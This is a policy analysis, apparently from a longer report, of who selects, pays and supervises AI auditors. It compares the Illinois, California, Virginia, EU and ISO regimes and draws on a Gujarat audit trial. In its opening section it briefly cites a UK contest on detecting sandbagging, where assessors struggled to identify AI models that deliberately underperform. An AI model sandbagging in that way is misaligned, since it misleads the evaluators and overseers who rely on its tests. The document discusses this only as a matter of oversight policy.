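The small number of qualified AI auditors is a separate problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted the new work than the researchers could use. If only three organisations could examine a frontier developer properly, and the developer hired two of them as consultants, a random draw that excluded conflicts of interest would have only one auditor to choose from. Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit would help, and so would a public team that could step in. Reliable fees might also attract new auditors. Nearly 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian pool after the reform, but they were already experienced accountants, and no comparable reserve of frontier AI auditors exists.

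None of this is a reason to let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Auditors have less reason to please a client who cannot dismiss them, whether they are reporting on sulphur dioxide or a hiring algorithm. The Italian reform supports this, because town auditors spend much of their time advising on budgets and judging whether officials collect taxes properly, which is harder to back-check than a pollution reading.

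But independence only removes a reason to hide faults. It does not make auditors work harder, and Duflo and colleagues expect that without checks many would take the money and do little. It also does not make faults easier to find. The blue team in the UK's sandbagging contest had no client to please and still judged only one model in five correctly at first.

Changing who pays the auditor would also leave much of the problem at frontier developers unsolved, because the developer would still control access. The outside investigators at OpenAI took no fee, but they could examine the agents' records only because OpenAI invited them. An assigned auditor would need a legal right to enter the company and see its records. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system in their survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, and they call the lack of such access the most significant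 weakness in AI auditing.

Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator already punished the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. New York's law has no similar penalty for an employer whose hiring software gets a bad result, so better auditors there might produce more accurate numbers without getting employers to change the software.

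Hiring software would still suit a similar trial, because a second assessor can recalculate the results and the work requires less specialised skill than examining a frontier model. A larger trial could give some employers only a randomly assigned auditor and others only back-checks, to begin separating the effects of measures that the Gujarat trial had to test together. That trial would need far more employers than have published audits in New York.

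## Which laws and standards decide who may audit AI

In Gujarat, false pollution readings became much rarer once plants could no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The AI audit laws that American states passed in 2026 all let companies choose their own auditors. They rely on conflict-of-interest rules, public registers and disclosure. The first compulsory audits begin in 2028, so for now the laws can be judged only by their wording.

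### Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on July 6, 2026. According to a law firm's note to clients, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York have similar laws for AI developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

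The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the whole Act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written plan for preventing catastrophes, and to publish a report with each new model. A catastrophe here means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The auditor would not have to check whether the company reported a serious incident to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

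The developer therefore writes much of the standard it is audited against. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skill. If it released a model that scored 65% without them, the auditor would have to report the lapse. Had the developer set the threshold at 90%, the same release would not have been a lapse. The Act requires the developer to describe its thresholds but does not set any. Outsiders can at least criticise a lax threshold, because the framework is public.

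Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to do much more than check paperwork. If a company announced that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but its internal tests suggested otherwise, a competent auditor would have to address the contradiction. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so the auditor would also have to judge what the company knew.

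For this work the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the Act names nobody to decide. If the developer offered only documents, the audit would probably reach at most the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

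The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw. Casper and colleagues had asked for this sort of disclosure.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may first remove what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the cuts where it can. The state's copy may have the same cuts, and the Act gives officials no clear right to the full version. But another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators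 evidently expected officials to obtain some.

### What counts as independent and competent in Illinois

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a company could argue that a large consulting contract does not. The Act also does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client, or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee takes a job with that client.

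Banning result-based pay doesn't remove the auditor's larger incentive, which is to keep the client. An auditor that charges $1 million a year and hopes to stay for another five years could still lose $5 million if the client replaces it because of what it reports.

The Illinois Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, could see nothing in an early draft "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Legislators then amended the bill, and Curran later became a sponsor, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

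No public body checks an auditor's competence before the audit starts, so the developer decides whether its auditor is competent enough. The attorney general could later sue the developer for failing to have a proper audit.

The Act penalizes only the developer, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It doesn't penalize careless or dishonest auditors or provide a way to bar them from further work, although other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. It might be cheaper than a deep audit, since using AI models to read one week of records for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000 at public prices. However, a company that skipped the audit would be breaking the law, and its customers would be able to see that.

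Illinois's law improves on New York City's hiring law in one important way, which is that a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can therefore act on an honest report, but developers also have a reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with.

### California registers auditors but does not require audits

California's governor approved two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells a certain kind of AI audit, and SB 813 creates an optional mark of expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency administers both. Some summaries of SB 813 name other bodies, probably because its drafts changed so much. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one version gave the job to the attorney general and later ones to a new commission, which the final law does not create.

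California's AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering, according to the statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A firm that checked whether a developer follows the safety framework California already requires would have to register. A researcher who sent fake CVs to hiring software probably would not, because that tests what the software does rather than the company's controls.

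To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, the laws it audits against, a short description of its services and its standard procedure. The procedure must name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registration requires no examination, and the agency does not have to judge whether the procedure is good. Curran's neighbour could register fairly easily, but the law would then require them to put together a team with the right skills for each audit.

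The conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

| Situation | Rule under AB 1405 |
|---|---|
| The auditor has a financial, business or employment tie to the client | No audit, if the tie would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| The auditor designed or ran the process under review | No audit of that process |
| A member of the team worked for the client in the past 12 months | That person may not join the audit, if the old job materially involved its subject |
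| A member of the team wants a job with the client | No seeking, negotiating or accepting one while working on the audit |
| The client pays for the audit | Allowed, if the pay is reasonable |

Legislators weakened one of these rules before the law was final. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law allows an auditor to start work for the client immediately after the audit, provided that nobody had discussed the job beforehand.

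Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the client a report that states the audit's scope and results, suggests remedies and identifies any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

Anybody can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, obtain the information it needs, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. An audit firm may not stop employees from reporting misconduct or punish them for doing so.

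Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the rules on independence and competence by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints that the agency passes on. This avoids duplication, since those standards are long-established and the board can already discipline its members. But they would also be exempt from any further standards of conduct that the agency adopts for AI auditors. In the EU, large accounting firms carried out nearly all the first audits of online platforms, and they tested little of what the platforms' algorithms did.

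### The optional expert designation

SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

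Applicants will have to show their qualifications and the tests, measurements and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates but may not let the fee depend on the outcome. It could lose its designation for reasons including misleading audit reports, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

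SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or be audited. Together, the two California laws regulate auditors, but the state does not yet require frontier developers to buy audits. Illinois does require this, but it does not regulate the auditors. An auditor that worked only on compliance with the Illinois law would probably not need to register in California, since AB 1405 has auditors list the California laws they audit against.

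Companies might still hire an IVO to impress customers or to prepare for a lawsuit. An early draft of the law gave them a strong legal incentive, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by an approved body had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the agency's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This change seems wise, because nobody yet knows how often these audits will miss serious faults, and the draft would have made it harder for people hurt by a wrongly certified model to win in court.

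The final law also requires less of the assessors. A 2026 draft defined IVOs by their expertise in judging whether systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements" and achieve demonstrable results, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 813*. The enacted version requires expertise in assessing risk, which is a more realistic requirement for a young field.

### Virginia's study of licensing

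Virginia considered a stricter system but postponed the decision. As introduced, HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to act as independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only requires a study.

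The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what standards exist, what other states do and what a verification system would cost. If it recommends such a system, it must also assess whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. The state budgeted $25,000 for the work (*Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That will not pay for much original research on how to test an auditor's competence.

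### The EU's assessment bodies

The EU's AI Act has the most developed system for supervising assessors, which it calls notified bodies, but these bodies will assess relatively few AI systems. A national authority checks each body's competence and independence, then designates it and notifies the European Commission.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the maker assesses its own system, so the CV-ranking software would need no outside assessor. Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features need one unless the maker has fully applied the EU's technical standards. Many medical devices and some other products already need an outside assessor under other EU laws, and that assessor also examines the AI. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts to do so, but these models do not go through notified bodies.

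A notified body must be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design such systems or sell advice that could compromise its judgement. It can see the training and test data, run its own tests and, if all other means have proved insufficient, examine the model's parameters. This right of access is much clearer than the one in Illinois. The national authority can suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts the body's competence.

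The maker still chooses the notified body and pays it. A public supervisor instead assesses biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

The rules for designating these bodies have applied since August 2025. As first adopted, the Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were behind schedule. A delay gives the assessors more time to hire. But late standards also give them more work, because makers of biometric systems cannot avoid an outside assessor by following the standards until those standards exist.

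### Accredited certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006

Companies anywhere can choose to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It covers tasks such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, which bars them from advising clients on the management systems they certify.

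A national accreditation body can assess a certifier against these standards, watch its auditors at work and withdraw the certifier's accreditation if they fall short. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another. On paper, this system has more layers of supervision than any other described here.

It is also the furthest from the AI itself, because the certificate is based on a controls audit. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so an unaccredited certifier can still sell certificates to customers who don't know the difference.

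### Who audits the auditors

The table compares the five systems. "Client" means the company under audit.

| System | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who checks the auditor | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Client | Client | The Act, in general terms, and the client's own framework | Nobody | Nobody but the client |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the client | Normally the client | The statute, industry standards and any rules the agency adds | The agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board for accountants | The agency, with the accountancy board handling cases against accountants |
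| California SB 813 | Client, if it wants an IVO | Client | The agency, after consulting working groups | The agency, on application and through yearly reports | The agency, under procedures it has yet to write |
| EU AI Act | Client, except for some public uses | Client | The Act and EU technical standards | A national authority, with the Commission behind it | The national authority |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Client | Client | ISO | An accreditation body, if the certifier seeks accreditation | The accreditation body, which can withdraw accreditation but not close the business |

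In Illinois, nobody is responsible for checking the auditors' work. The attorney general can examine a developer's conduct and may notice that an auditor missed something, but has no power under the Act to inspect the auditor's files or stop it from taking more clients. New York City's hiring law has the same gap.

California's AB 1405 provides for investigations only after someone reports misconduct. A client with a favourable report has no reason to complain, and the public may never see the report, which leaves the audit firm's employees and perhaps its competitors. New York's experience suggests that an agency that waits for complaints will receive very few about something the public cannot see. The requirement to keep documents for ten years would let California's agency inspect a random sample of audits, as the American regulator of financial auditors does, but the law does not provide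 for such inspections.

Supervision of IVOs should be closer because the agency has to approve each one. But the yearly report each IVO must file covers its methods, governance and funding, not the accuracy of its audits. An organisation with impressive staff could do careless work and keep its designation for years. None of the three American laws requires back-checks.

Illinois could borrow much of what it lacks by accepting only auditors that California has designated as IVOs or that a recognised accreditation body has approved. California's criteria are due by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so Illinois would have little to borrow from California in the first year. Without relying on another state, Illinois legislators could also give the attorney general power to demand an auditor's working papers.

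### Whether the laws come too early

The most common objection is that there is no profession to regulate yet. Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". Bennett argued that AI auditing has no objective standards and no framework for judging auditors, so a register would encourage audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, called it "a good first step". He compared AI audits with audits of company accounts, and said businesses would not work without those.

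Bennett is right about the state of the field. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and when the British government counted companies offering AI assurance, only a minority specialised in it. A register that admits almost anyone could also make weak auditors look more credible than they are, even with a disclaimer on its website.

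But a profession could take a very long time to form by itself, because low demand is one of the reasons it has not formed already. The delayed start dates are a reasonable compromise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. A register would also tell the state who the auditors are and what methods they claim to use, which nobody in California now knows. The objection applies more strongly to relying on registration alone than to registering auditors while the agency defines competence. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that backed both bills, called them complementary, perhaps for a similar reason.

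The cost of registration could limit who audits AI. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. An accounting firm could afford that, but a small non-profit might have to leave the market. The law caps fees at the cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover it, so the state could subsidise small auditors.

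The trade group TechNet raised a different problem in Illinois, that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. This is only partly true, because an auditor can check as a matter of fact whether a company published its framework or ran the tests it promised, and needs judgement only to decide things like whether a statement about risk was misleading or a deviation was material. Financial auditors make similar judgements, but they have a century of rules and court cases to guide them. An Illinois auditor will have no precedents, and a nervous one may say as little as possible, as auditors in the EU did when they gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

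### Whether the rules will fragment

Similar laws may soon follow. In the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would add "third party verifiers" to the state's law on AI developers. In Congress, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on independent verification. Fathom, which California's legislature lists as the source of SB 813, writes in *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* that another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, names IVOs.

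Existing laws differ on who may audit a developer. Suppose a researcher led a developer's safety testing until six months ago, then joined an audit firm. California would bar the researcher from auditing that testing, but Illinois would apparently allow it if the report disclosed the conflict of interest. A developer subject to both laws could end up paying two teams to read the same documents.

Both states have tried to limit this. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state's, but only if officials find that the federal law requires equivalent or stricter audits. SB 813 tells the California agency to follow existing auditing standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements. According to Levi and colleagues, the states also use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, except that New York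 adds a test based on the cost of computing.

Some variety is useful while nobody knows which rules work. If Illinois audits turn out to be lenient and those by California's IVOs do not, legislators will learn something they could not have learned under a single national rule. But they would need to see the audit reports to compare them, and California does not require the reports to be published.

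### Whether developers will write the standards

SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers often know best which tests are possible and which are easy to cheat, and they have a reason to point out when a proposed rule would suit only one company. But the companies also share an interest in cheap audits that rarely find fault, and the law does not limit how many seats their engineers may fill.

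California could cap how many members of the groups are paid by developers, just as the American board that oversees financial auditors caps how many of its members are accountants. The agency keeps the final decision and must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so an outsider could at least compare what the groups proposed with what the agency adopted.

In Illinois, developers can influence the standards they are audited against without sitting on any committee. Each developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and auditors check whether the developer follows its framework. If every large developer adopted the same lax practice, an auditor could truthfully report that all of them complied.

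*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standing board to develop audit methods and keep revising them, as similar institutions do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. The paper argues that writing more auditing standards can do harm, because the standards contradict one another and fall behind the technology while companies ignore them. It also calls for audits to cover how a company develops its systems, not only the finished product.

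California's agency will do part of this job, because it has to review its criteria regularly. But those criteria mostly concern who is qualified, and the gaps in past audits were often in method. A standards board could decide how large a sample an auditor needs, when it must test the live system, and whether it may accept the client's own reading of the law. If the EU had had such a board, it might have prevented auditors of online platforms from checking only 25 items.

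A board would face the same pressure from developers as the working groups, and perhaps more, since its decisions would apply to every audit. Someone would still have to check the auditors' files to see whether they had followed the standards. Manheim and colleagues' proposal would fit Illinois best if the same board, or the attorney general, could also inspect audits and bar auditors who did them badly.
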